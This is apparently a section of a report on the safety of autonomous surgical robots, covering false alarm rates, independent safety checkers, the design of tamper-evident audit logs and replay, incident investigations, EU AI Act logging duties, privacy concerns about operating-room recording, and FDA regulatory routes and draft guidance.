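The published false alarm rates count different things, so they need careful reading. The 2.5% in the surgical experiment is a rate per run of a short task, not per decision. It is based on two false alarms in 80 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 8.7%. If an operation consisted of 17 such tasks (the number of steps in SRT-H's procedure), each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 35% of operations would have at least one.

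Whether that is acceptable depends on how much attention the alarms take up and how serious the failures are. The table shows 21 false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm makes the surgeon look at the screen for 30 seconds, the team loses about 10 minutes of attention for each failure it catches. That is worthwhile if the failure is a cut through the main bile duct, which can need major repair surgery, but not if it is a slightly crooked grasp that the robot would have corrected by itself. The calculation also assumes that surgeons still look properly at the twenty-first alarm, and they may not.

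Designers can reserve the strictest checks for actions that cannot be undone. If each check has a 2% false alarm rate, checking only the cuts through the duct and the artery would interrupt about 4% of gallbladder operations. Designers can also require a second measurement to confirm an alarm before the robot stops, though this will dismiss some real alarms.

### When the checker is the weaker judge

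Checks based on equations and rules can overrule learned software, even though researchers adopted that software because it copes better with soft tissue. Schmidgall and colleagues write that simulation cannot match the physical and visual complexity of living tissue, and that tearing, cutting and stretching are especially hard to model. *SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety filters for surgical robots, states that rule-based controllers without learning tend to be so cautious that they often fail at the task. A checker with a poor model of the tissue would reject good actions and approve bad ones.

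Kim, Iturrate and colleagues acknowledge that barrier functions normally guarantee safety only with a model, which is difficult to derive for robots that touch tissue. Their version needs no model of the forces and assumes only that the arm's built-in controller follows a commanded velocity quickly enough, which engineers can test on a bench. Under that assumption, the proof guarantees that the tip stays out of the forbidden zone. If the tumour shifts after someone has drawn the zone, the robot still avoids the original zone, which is now in the wrong place.

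Hu and colleagues instead learn the model from demonstrations. Their filter measures the error in the model's predictions and shrinks the safe region to account for it. It also keeps the robot close to positions that occurred in the demonstrations, since the model is unreliable elsewhere. The filter can be added to any learned controller. The team tested it with several, in simulation and on a research da Vinci, and report a "near-zero" rate of violations.

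That is a good result, but "near-zero" is weaker than the guarantee in the paper's title. The learned model also describes only the instrument's position and orientation, not how the tissue responds. And a checker that learns from the same kind of demonstrations as the proposer is less independent of it, which makes it less useful as a check.

Another response is to accept that the checker has limits and monitor them. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), propose that a machine carry a description of its own parts and another of the conditions under which it was certified, so that it can detect when it is leaving those conditions. In their example, a sensor that should report 20 times a second slows to 10, and the machine stops relying on it. A surgical checker could monitor its own assumptions in the same way. If the tissue moves further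 than the checker's model predicted, the checker's approval should no longer count.

The most convincing reply is that checking can be much easier than doing. Nobody has managed to write rules for separating a duct from inflamed fat, but rules can be written for counting closed clips, measuring the distance to a marked vessel or tracing a glowing tube to see whether it forks. The checker can contain far less surgical knowledge than the network and still answer these particular questions better.

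The independent checker should have no more authority than its information justifies. Before a cut, it can have a veto, because a wrong rejection causes a short delay, while a wrong approval may let the robot cut a bile duct. It should not choose a different place to cut, which it is not equipped to do. During bleeding, delay is dangerous, and a veto based on a doubtful tissue model could do more harm than the error it is meant to prevent. The checker should then limit force and keep the instruments away from marked structures, and leave the choice of where to pinch the artery to the learned software or the surgeon.

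## Audit logs for reconstructing an operation

The fourth item on Fiazza and Fiorini's list is an audit log, a protected record of the robot's decisions and messages. People can use it to find out how the robot came to make a wrong decision that its checks missed. Fiazza and Fiorini treat the log as a by-product of a robot that monitors itself and alerts the surgeon, and they expect courts to need it. They argue that nobody can substantiate a claim of harm without the data that the robot had to monitor to decide safely. A certifier can therefore check that the record of each decision includes every measurement the robot needed to make it.

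### Contents and format

An investigator will want to know what the robot sensed, what it concluded, which alternatives it rejected, what it did, what it told the team, and when. A record that can answer these questions might have the following fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that a gap is visible |
| Times | The robot's clock and the recorder's clock |
| Type | Sensed, concluded, chose, did, told or acknowledged |
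| Content | The measurement, conclusion, command or message |
| Alternatives | Each rejected option, with its score or the rule that excluded it |
| Versions | The software, network weights and settings in use |
| Raw data | A pointer to the exact pictures and sensor readings |
| Hash | A fingerprint that ties the record to the one before it |

Suppose the clips slide off the gallbladder's artery just after the robot cuts it, as in the earlier recovery example. Part of the log, reduced to three fields, could look like this:

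| Time | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07.310 | Did | Closed scissors on artery; three closed clips counted beforehand |
| 10:42:11.480 | Sensed | Red area spreading from end of artery; two clips missing |
| 10:42:11.690 | Concluded | Arterial bleeding (0.91); oozing from liver (0.07) |
| 10:42:13.420 | Chose | Pinch artery, then clip. Rejected: clip first (no clip applier loaded); freeze (bleeding would continue) |
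| 10:42:14.400 | Did | Released gallbladder; moved left forceps towards artery |
| 10:42:14.450 | Told | "Artery clip lost. Pinching artery with left forceps. Load clip." |
| 10:42:14.530 | Told | Alarm visible on console; tone sounding |
| 10:42:16.900 | Acknowledged | Surgeon pressed pedal |
| 10:42:20.350 | Did | Closed left forceps on artery |
| 10:42:22.400 | Sensed | No fresh blood for 2 seconds |

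If the video shows the clips sliding off at 10:42:08.900, the robot detected the problem after 2.6 seconds and pinched the artery after 11.5 seconds, within the 20 seconds for which the open end stays visible. But it identified arterial bleeding at 10:42:11.690 and didn't send the alarm until 10:42:14.450, nearly three seconds later. The assistant could have used that time to reach for a clip. Without the "concluded" entry, which records when the robot identified the bleeding, the investigator would have seen an alarm and an action at almost the same moment and found nothing to criticise.

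The alternatives field is the hardest to fill. A rule-based planner can list the options it ruled out, and a network that labels tubes computes a score for every label. But a network that turns pictures directly into movements may never produce a list of options, and the log should not contain one invented afterwards.

The closest published format is the draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), which covers robots that interact with people. One record identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, another gives the number and dates of the stored records, and the rest hold operational data. These data can include the commanded and actual position of each motor, camera pictures, text the robot received or displayed, and a code and a reason for each decision. Nearly all of these fields are optional, including the decision.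 A surgical version would have to make several of them compulsory and add a field for rejected alternatives.

### Clocks and the order of events

The cameras, joint controllers and console may each have their own clock. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for quartz, will be off by 0.14 seconds after two hours. That error can hide whether the surgeon pressed "stop" before or after the scissors began to close.

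To correct for this, the recorder can measure how far another clock is from its own. It sends a message at time t₁ on its own clock, the robot receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ on the robot's clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ on the recorder's. The robot's clock is ahead by

θ = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

If the four times are 0, 105, 106 and 11 milliseconds, θ is 100 milliseconds. The formula assumes that the message takes equally long in both directions. Here the two journeys took 10 milliseconds in total, so the estimate can be wrong by at most 5 milliseconds. The recorder should repeat the measurement throughout the operation and log each result.

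Under the draft standard, each operational record contains both the robot's time and the recorder's, so that an investigator can see when they disagree. In the standard's sample log, a command to run has the time 08:40:27.1, the same as an earlier command to halt, but it appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is presumably a typing error, but in a real log an investigator would have to work out whether the time or the position was wrong. Alt and colleagues record their laboratory robot's actions with times in microseconds, but that precision helps only if the clocks agree to a similar degree.

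### Replaying a learned decision

An investigator can check a written rule by reading it, but has to run a neural network again to see what it does with a given picture. The network's output depends on more than the picture. It can be written as

a = π_θ(o, m, z)

where θ stands for the weights, o for the current input, m for anything the software remembers from earlier moments, and z for random numbers. The log has to fix all four.

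The log should identify the weights by a hash of the file, not just a version number, because a technician might change a setting without changing the number. The manufacturer should keep the file itself. The log should also record the results of the robot's self-tests. For example, an investigator examining an arm covered by the da Vinci recall that the FDA announced would need to know which software the arm was running and whether it had failed the test for bent screws.

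The log has to store the exact array of numbers that entered the network, because ordinary video compression discards detail that people don't notice but a network may react to. It also has to store the network's memory, because some robots use images from more than one moment. The upper network of the SRT-H gallbladder robot, for example, takes the five latest endoscope images, so a replay needs all five.

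Some networks generate a movement by starting from random noise and refining it. The computer produces this noise from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise. If the log lacks the seed, an investigator can find out how often the network would choose the wrong duct from that picture, but not whether the noise used that day would have led it to do so.

Even with all four, a replay may differ slightly. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors often change the order. If "cystic duct" scored 0.5001 and "main bile duct" 0.4999, rounding could reverse the result. Alt and colleagues pack their robot's software into containers, which bundle a program with the exact versions of everything it needs. However, a container does not determine how the hardware rounds.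 The log should also store the original output, so that an investigator can check whether the replay matches it.

Replay can also help test whether a reason in the log caused the robot's action. If a written rule blocked a cut because it counted only two clips, the rule is the cause. But suppose a second network generates the explanation "tube too short for three clips" after the first network's decision not to place them. That explanation may sound right without having influenced the decision.

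An investigator can test the robot's stated reason for a decision by changing that reason and running the decision again. Suppose the robot refused to clip and gave a free length of 9 mm as its reason. The investigator replaces 9 with 14 and changes nothing else. If the robot still refuses, the length did not cause the refusal, unless another factor was sufficient on its own. This test works well when one module passes the length to another as a separate number. When the length is only implicit in an image, the investigator has to alter the image, which may introduce artefacts that the network reacts to. The components with a known meaning that Fiazza and Fiorini prefer make the test easier, because they give investigators a specific value to change.

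### Showing that an alarm reached the team

Fiazza and Fiorini want the log to confirm what the robot actually communicated, not just what its software sent. A program can send an alarm to an unplugged monitor or to a window hidden behind another. The log should therefore record sending, display and acknowledgement as separate events, each with its own time.

To record the display, the manufacturer could store a copy of the picture sent to the screen and have the screen report that it is switched on. A small light sensor at the edge of the screen, over a patch that flashes with each alarm, would be stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on the software that drew the alarm. A microphone can provide similar evidence that the tone sounded. To record the acknowledgement, the robot can require a pedal press that has no other function.

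A pedal press shows that somebody reacted to the alarm, but they may not have understood it. In the invented log, the surgeon pressed the pedal 2.4 seconds after the alarm appeared, long enough to read ten words. A press after 0.2 seconds should make an investigator suspect a reflex.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) makes a related criticism of logging in general. Typical logs cover inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion between people and software about who is responsible for what. A surgical log can capture some of this confusion by recording who was in control at each moment and which decisions the surgeon approved, changed or overrode. It will still miss misunderstandings that did not affect how anyone used the controls.

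### Storage for a two-hour operation

A robot with four cameras, like SRT-H, might produce the following in two hours. The figures are rough estimates.

| Data | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Video for people to watch | Four cameras, 10 megabits per second each | 36 GB |
| Exact network inputs | Four pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, 30 times a second | 130 GB |
| Joint positions, forces and motor commands | 100 values, 1,000 times a second | 5.8 GB |
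| Decisions, alarms and acknowledgements | Ten records a second, 2 kilobytes each | 0.14 GB |
| Total | | 172 GB |

The log of one operation takes up 172 GB, so 500 operations a year produce 86 terabytes, a noticeable but affordable storage expense for a hospital. The decisions take up less than a thousandth of the space, and almost all the rest is images. Storing the images uncompressed at full high-definition resolution would raise the total to more than 5 terabytes per operation.

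A better way to save log space is to keep the exact inputs that led the robot to each new conclusion, however early it came. Keeping only the inputs from the minute or so around each clip and cut would save most of the space, but it could miss an earlier error, such as the robot mislabelling the duct ten minutes before it cuts.

Sampling less often saves space, but the lost detail matters much more than the space saved. The draft standard suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds by default, and camera images every ten. Those intervals may suit a wheeled care-home robot, but in surgery a whole cut could fall between two records. The draft also overwrites the oldest records when the memory is full. A surgical recorder needs room for the longest plausible operation, and it should stop overwriting as soon as anyone reports an incident.

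Other parts of the draft also suit surgical robots. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a faulty recorder cannot disturb the robot. The general-purpose recorder in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) uses a configuration file that lists a particular robot's data sources. Engineers adapt the recorder to another robot by changing this file and adding filters for new kinds of data. A certifier could also use the file as a list of what the recorder should contain.

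### Hash chains

A log is weak evidence if the company or hospital that holds it can alter it unnoticed. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short number, its hash, and a cryptographic hash function makes it practically impossible to find a different record with the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers the previous hash as well as the new record:

Hᵢ = h(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is record number i, h is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".

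A simplified example shows the effect, with the numbers 12, 30 and 45 as the records. We get each hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the record and keeping the last two digits, starting from 0. The hashes are 12, 14 and 43. If somebody later changes the 30 to 31, they become 12, 15 and 50. An investigator who knows that the final hash should be 43 can then tell that something is wrong. A real hash has about 256 bits, and nobody can restore its old value by adjusting another record, which would be easy in this example.

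The investigator must get the correct final hash from a source outside the log, because whoever controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate all the later hashes so that the chain is still consistent. The robot should therefore send its latest hash at short intervals to somebody with no interest in the outcome, such as an outside timestamping service. If it does so once a minute, a forger has at most a minute to rewrite events. Sending the number of records with each hash also makes it possible to detect whether anyone has cut off the end of the log.

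The draft standard gives each record a checksum from a non-cryptographic hash function. The checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a matching one. Alt and colleagues store each record of a robot's task under its cryptographic hash, so that any later change is detectable.

A hash cannot show that a record was true when the robot wrote it. If a broken sensor reports that an instrument's jaws are closed when they are open, the hash chain preserves the false reading. If an alarm fails to sound and the software doesn't log the failure, the record numbers will still have no gap. Only a source that fails in different ways, such as a video of the room, can expose these errors.

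### Recorders in hospitals and research

Commercial surgical robots already keep logs, mostly for maintenance. The large da Vinci study that UroToday described, for example, relied on the manufacturer's database. Such data describe the machine and the surgeon's commands, but not clinical decisions by the robot, because a da Vinci makes none. Outside researchers generally depend on the manufacturer for access.

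Some hospitals have installed a separate operating-room black box, which records synchronised video, sound and the patient's vital signs throughout the operation. *The OR black box in urology* (Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems and cites first-year results from one, which found a median of 20 errors per operation, far more than anyone would write in an operation report. In a staff survey, *Interprofessional staff perspectives on the adoption of or black box technology*, one respondent valued "objective documentation of exactly what was and was not said". An investigator needs both this recording and the robot's log, with their clocks aligned, because the log lacks this evidence and the recording cannot show why the robot chose a tube.

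The ethical black box, which Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017, is the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder for robots that make decisions. They chose the name because they considered it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. That same year, Charisi and colleagues wanted it to include the internal states of any software that weighs ethical choices, but they left open what data to record, how often and for how long, and how to protect privacy. *Robot Accident Investigation*, a 2020 paper from the same research programme, adds the decisions of the robot's AI to what the box should record. The 2022 draft standard specifies the format and frequency of recording, at least for slow robots, but not how to protect privacy.

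IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems completed in 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A robot can therefore score high for investigators and low for users. Certifiers can use these levels to set requirements, but the standard does not specify a file format for logs, so two robots at the same level may produce logs that require different programs to read.

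### Investigations and disputes

Nobody seems to have published an investigation that used an autonomous surgical robot's log to reconstruct its decisions. The best test of this kind of investigation used a wearable robot, a powered exoskeleton. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers in a mock warehouse in February 2024. The wearer, "Paul", scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later Paul carried on lifting boxes without a supervisor, and a box fell on his face. A recorder stored 12 values once a second: muscle signals, the resulting commands to the motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

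Two investigators who knew nothing of the script inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the data. They established with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power during the lift, because every value dropped to zero. The organisers had cut the power, but Paul was holding nothing at the time. The scuffle was harder to reconstruct. The elbow data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague. But a fault that day had kept the muscle signals out of the log, so the investigators could not be sure.

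Several lessons from the exercise apply to surgical robots. A row of zeros can mean that either the robot or the recorder has failed, so the investigators recommended logging a regular "heartbeat" to show that the robot is powered and working. They found the raw numbers hard to interpret and asked for a tool to plot or replay them. They also wished they had read the data before the interviews so they could have asked better questions, but they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

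Surgical robots, like exoskeletons, need a heartbeat signal. Esposito, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery*, reviewed 205 operations on children with a da Vinci and found seven technical incidents, none of which harmed a patient. In two, the robot shut down because somebody accidentally disconnected a power cable. A recorder on the same power supply would stop too, so it needs its own battery. In three others, the arms lagged behind the surgeon's hands. The team documented all seven incidents through the hospital's quality procedures and reported those involving the robot's components to the manufacturer. But to determine whether the robot was slow or the surgeon was impatient, an investigator would need the time of each command and each movement.

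No court seems to have decided a case based on a surgical robot's log. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a US patient sued after a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during his prostate operation in 2005 and the surgeon had to finish without it. The courts ruled for the manufacturer without a trial because the patient had no expert evidence that a defect had caused his injuries.

According to Axios' *Hospitals are taking on a surgical robot "monopoly"* (2021), a hospital alleged that Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, remotely shut down its robot during a procedure after the hospital said it was considering another company for maintenance. The surgeon had to convert to open surgery. Intuitive (2021) replied that it cannot shut down a robot remotely during a procedure, and that a da Vinci may stop automatically if it detects a serious error or unsafe use. A complete audit log would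 show whether the shutdown followed a remote command or a fault. But the hospital would have little reason to accept Intuitive's account of the log if no one else could read it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal questions, says that reconstruction requires technical logs, maintenance and training records, video where the law permits keeping it, and an account of what people did. It warns that establishing causes may be practically impossible without audit trails that different systems can read.

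### Logging duties in law

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duty. Its Article 12, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale and oversee its use. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, so a surgical robot that uses machine learning would normally qualify.

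The article is much less specific than Fiazza and Fiorini's fourth item. It lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. For surgical robots, it doesn't mention rejected alternatives or messages to the user.

Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. Manufacturers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the same minimum for deployers, which here means hospitals. Six months is short for surgery, because a damaged bile duct can narrow slowly and cause symptoms years later, when patients in many countries can still sue.

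None of this binds makers of surgical robots yet. The amendment of July 2026 moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and Cooley, another law firm, names medical devices among those products. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), robots already on the market by the new date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

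The European Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit the AI Act's duties because other product law already protects people at least as well. It may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the logging capability and the manufacturer's duty to keep logs, but not Article 26, which contains the hospital's duty. The Commission could therefore narrow what the robot has to record, while hospitals would still have to keep whatever logs it produces. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that such limits must not lower the overall level of protection.

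The United States has no counterpart to Article 12 for surgical robots. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and the often sparse reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed came from this system. The agency's cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices log security events, such as login attempts. Neither the reporting rules nor the guidance requires a robot to record why it chose a particular tube.

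### Privacy, surveillance and control

*Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 699 professionals and 132 patients in France. Of the patients, 84.8% favoured recording. But more than 80% of the professionals expected managers to use the recordings for surveillance and control, and more than three-quarters feared that the recordings would be used against staff in legal proceedings. Mistrust of working in a room with a recorder was more common in anaesthesia teams (62.7%) than in surgical teams (53.6%). These figures may overstate the fear, because few respondents had worked with a recorder and most people who opened the questionnaire did not complete it.

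Risch and colleagues found that 304 of 316 urology patients in Kiel agreed to have their operation video stored. The surgeons handed out the questionnaires themselves, which may have made it harder to refuse. The patients also set conditions, with 84.5% wanting the hospital to remove identifying details before passing the video on and 82.0% wanting access to it.

Staff attitudes to recording in the operating room seem to depend partly on local law and culture. *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision* contrasts a Danish survey, in which staff were neutral or positive, with a Canadian one that found more worry about data safety and lawsuits. The same review reports that video more often supports clinicians in legal disputes than harms them. That may not reassure a nurse who expects the hospital, rather than a court, to watch the video.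 In *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, a survey of 50 nurses, one of the nine who answered an open question called the recorder "a way to punish team members". Hospital administrators interviewed for the *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* in Ottawa wanted assurances that nobody would use the recordings to punish staff.

These surveys concern cameras and microphones in the room. A robot's own log can omit voices and faces, which makes it easier to accept, but it still shows how long each surgeon took to answer an alarm and how often they overrode the robot. A hospital could use those figures to rank its surgeons, and surgeons who expected that might acknowledge alarms quickly instead of reading them. Investigators can also misuse a record unintentionally. *Surgery is Thinking* warns of hindsight bias, in which viewers who know the outcome judge a decision using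 information the surgeon did not have.

Ownership of recordings is also unsettled. *Surgery is Thinking* points out that the hospital, the patient and the surgeon may all have a claim to a recording. In the French survey, about 98% of professionals wanted clear rules on ownership and permitted uses. The manufacturer is also a claimant, and a powerful one if only its software can read the file. It has a fair interest in protecting its network's weights, and engineers need the data to correct faults, but it should not be the only judge of evidence about its own product.

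A workable compromise would give the hospital a complete copy of the log in a documented format at the end of each operation, while an outside body holds the hashes. The manufacturer would receive the technical data without names. To replay an operation, it could run the network on its own computers with an independent expert present, which would keep the weights secret. Regulators and industry have not yet agreed on such an arrangement. The agenda for the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026) session in July still listed the governance of black boxes as a topic for discussion.

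### An acceptance test

A certifier can find out whether a log is good enough by asking outsiders to use it. The exoskeleton exercise is a good model, with one change: the investigators should begin with the log alone, because witnesses can fill gaps that a certifier needs to see. The organisers would stage incidents on a simulator or a perfused animal organ and film everything with independent cameras. The investigators would include a surgeon and an engineer, neither with ties to the manufacturer, and would use only the documentation that a hospital receives. The staged incidents might include these:

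| Incident | What the investigators should find |
|---|---|
| The clips slide off the artery | The times of detection, alarm and pinch |
| The surgeon presses "stop" 50 milliseconds after the scissors start to close | Which came first |
| The robot labels the wrong tube by a narrow margin | The rejected label and both scores |
| Someone unplugs the monitor before an alarm | The robot sent the alarm but nobody could see it |
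| The joint data are missing for a minute | The gap, and which questions it leaves open |
| Someone edits a record afterwards | That the log has changed, and where |
| Nothing goes wrong | No incident |

For each incident, the investigators would answer the same questions about what the robot sensed, inferred, rejected, did and reported to the team, and say how confident they are in each answer. An answer of "cannot tell" should count against the log, but a confident wrong answer should count against it more heavily, since it could send an innocent surgeon to court or leave a dangerous fault in place. If investigators reconstruct 29 varied incidents without an error, the certifier can be 95% confident that they would succeed with more than 90% of incidents of that kind.

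They should also replay a sample of the learned decisions and compare each result with the logged output. They would watch the film and interview the team only after this. The certifier should then count how many of their answers change, and look most closely at the changed answers they had been sure of.

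## What regulators and standards require today

No law in force in December 2026 requires manufacturers to give a surgical robot all four features that Fiazza and Fiorini listed. Some rules cover parts of them, and regulators could use their existing powers to require the rest. But most of the rules were written when a surgeon steered every instrument.

### How autonomy changes the US route

The 510(k) route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to a predicate. By law, the two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

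The FDA could refuse to treat a level 4 gallbladder robot as equivalent to the da Vinci, even if its maker names the da Vinci as its predicate and the arms, instruments and camera are nearly identical. With the da Vinci, the surgeon tells the cystic duct from the main bile duct, but the level 4 robot has to do this itself. How reliably it does so is a different question of safety, which reviewers of the da Vinci did not have to ask.

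The FDA's product definitions also refer to human control. For robots built into an operating table, the FDA describes arms "controlled by a qualified user through the operator console". For a type of keyhole robot that lets the surgeon work inside the sterile area, it specifies control by a qualified surgeon. A robot that chooses its own clip positions does not fit either description well.

A new type of device with no predicate starts in class III by law, however low its risk. The manufacturer can then apply for premarket approval or make a De Novo request to move the device down to class I or II. The FDA moves it to class II if special controls (binding requirements for that type of device) would give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. For AquaBeam's type, the special controls include tests of how accurately the water jet hits its target, animal tests to show that it spares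 neighbouring tissue, and training in how to override or stop the cutting.

De Novo classification is probably the quickest way to make the four items binding in the United States. When the FDA classifies the first robot that decides where to clip, it could make tested default behaviours or a decision log a special control. Every later robot of that type would then have to comply, and no new legislation would be needed. However, the agency might write the controls around the first applicant's design, so a poor log in that robot could set a low standard for later ones. Under premarket approval, by contrast, the FDA judges each product on its own evidence, which usually includes a clinical trial.

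It is hard to predict which regulatory route a given robot would take. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a guide for manufacturers, treats premarket approval as likely at autonomy levels 4 and 5. Agler, who works in the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, says only that the class may change when a manufacturer adds autonomy. The level of autonomy is not a legal criterion. FDA's notice for an earlier workshop, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), describes these devices as class II, and the agency has since put robots at level 3 in the same class. SAGES (2025), the surgical society, objects that the classes were meant for devices with fixed functions and are poorly suited to robots with built-in AI.

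Manufacturers can formally ask the FDA for advice before they build a robot, and according to Agler, the agency answers in writing within about 70 days. She suggests reducing the risks of autonomy through human factors tests (trials of how people use the device), bench tests, animal and clinical studies, and validation of the algorithm. Her list covers kinds of evidence, whereas Fiazza and Fiorini list features of the robot. A manufacturer could run every test on Agler's list on a robot that has no recovery plans, and the tests might or might not reveal that it needs them.

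One type of medical device already has something close to the first item. Agler refers manufacturers to FDA guidance on physiological closed-loop control, in which a machine measures the patient's condition and adjusts the treatment, as some ventilators do. The international standard for such controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, includes a "fallback mode" that the device enters after a fault. The standard does not apply directly to a clip applier, which does not regulate oxygen or blood pressure, but a manufacturer could borrow the fallback mode and find reviewers familiar with it.

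Under US law, software that only advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four conditions, which Agler lists. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, since approval means little if the clinician cannot check the advice. Another is that the software does not process medical images, so a program that labels ducts in a camera picture is a device even if a surgeon makes every cut.

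The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and this limit matters more as robots become more autonomous. The editorial *Medical robotics* (Yang, 2017) argued that a robot at level 5, and possibly level 4, is a device that also practises medicine. It suggested that the FDA could certify the design as safe, while the "robotic surgeon" would need a separate licence or certificate. US states license surgeons one at a time, but one examination could cover a thousand robots running the same network weights, until the next software update. No medical board seems to have offered such an examination.

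### The draft guidance of September 2026

The FDA released draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices in September 2026. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device centre's list of updates, includes it under 24 September. It seems to be the centre's first formal guidance on surgical robots, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by Medmarc, which insures device makers. The draft is not binding, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations, even when final.

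The FDA's draft guidance is 50 pages long, according to Kelly (2026) in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. It covers what manufacturers should submit on system stability, latency, the motion and position of instruments, the camera view, software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

Stability and latency are the classic problems of a robot that copies a surgeon's hand movements. An unstable arm overshoots, corrects too strongly and begins to oscillate. Latency is the delay between the surgeon's movement and the instrument's. If the surgeon's hand moves at 50 mm per second and the delay is 0.1 seconds, the instrument is 5 mm behind, which is more than the width of many cystic ducts.

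An autonomous robot's arm can also oscillate, and there is also a delay between taking a picture and moving. Tests of position control would reveal some of the faults that should trigger a default behaviour, such as an arm that drifts when it should stay still. But none of the topics Kelly lists covers how a robot chooses what to do.

That is probably deliberate, since the draft excludes autonomous robots and remotely operated ones, whose console is outside the operating room. Medmarc reports that the FDA considers some of the draft's recommendations potentially relevant to both. The draft covers teleoperated systems that are run by software and under a qualified practitioner's "direct control or supervision".

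The word "supervision" makes the boundary unclear. TSolution One and AquaBeam both work under a surgeon's supervision, but neither copies a surgeon's hand movements in the way the description suggests. If "autonomous" means level 4 and above, these two might fall under the draft. If the term includes any robot that performs a step on its own, the seven robots that Lee and colleagues placed at levels 2 and 3 have no dedicated guidance.

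The exclusions also affect robots that the US government is paying to develop. Medmarc reports that in August 2026 the health research agency ARPA-H announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. The draft excludes both interventional catheters and autonomous systems, so a stroke robot that steers a catheter by itself could be outside its scope on both grounds.

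Most of the reported comments ask for less burdensome guidance. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade group, asked the FDA in a letter of 23 November to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also asked for a more risk-based document, with clearer expectations on cybersecurity and training, in a letter that Targeted News Service listed on 8 December. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with the agency's other guidance, and answers about animal testing and simulation.

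Risk-based guidance would let manufacturers match their safeguards to the hazards they identify. This is sensible for sterilisation or wireless links, where the hazards are well known. It works less well for a robot's decisions, because a manufacturer that overlooks a hazard will see no need for a safeguard against it. Fiazza and Fiorini's list prescribes features but sets no thresholds, which may suit autonomous robots better while there is so little experience with them.

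Whether the final guidance accepts simulated tests matters particularly for robots that learn their behaviour, because success in a simulator does not reliably predict success on a physical robot. If it does accept them, it should require the manufacturer to show how closely the simulator's results match those of the real machine.

### The December workshop

The FDA took up the excluded robots at its public workshop on 2 and 3 December. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians, regulatory specialists, patients and the public to describe their experience with such robots, to help the agency evaluate the robots' benefits and risks. Medmarc lists the planned topics as terminology, the main technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy, including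 policy for robots not yet on the market.

The scope of any future guidance depends on its terminology. Researchers disagree about the autonomy levels of AquaBeam and bone-milling robots because some look at who plans the procedure and others at who cuts. A manufacturer cannot tell whether a rule for "autonomous" robots applies to its product until the FDA picks one of these tests.

RAPS quotes the view that developments in several fields have "accelerated" the autonomous capabilities of medical robots. However, a workshop cannot impose requirements, so the FDA would have to follow it with guidance, or with special controls when it classifies a particular robot. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made surgical robots one of its guidance priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. That may only mean finishing the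 September draft, which would still leave out autonomous robots.

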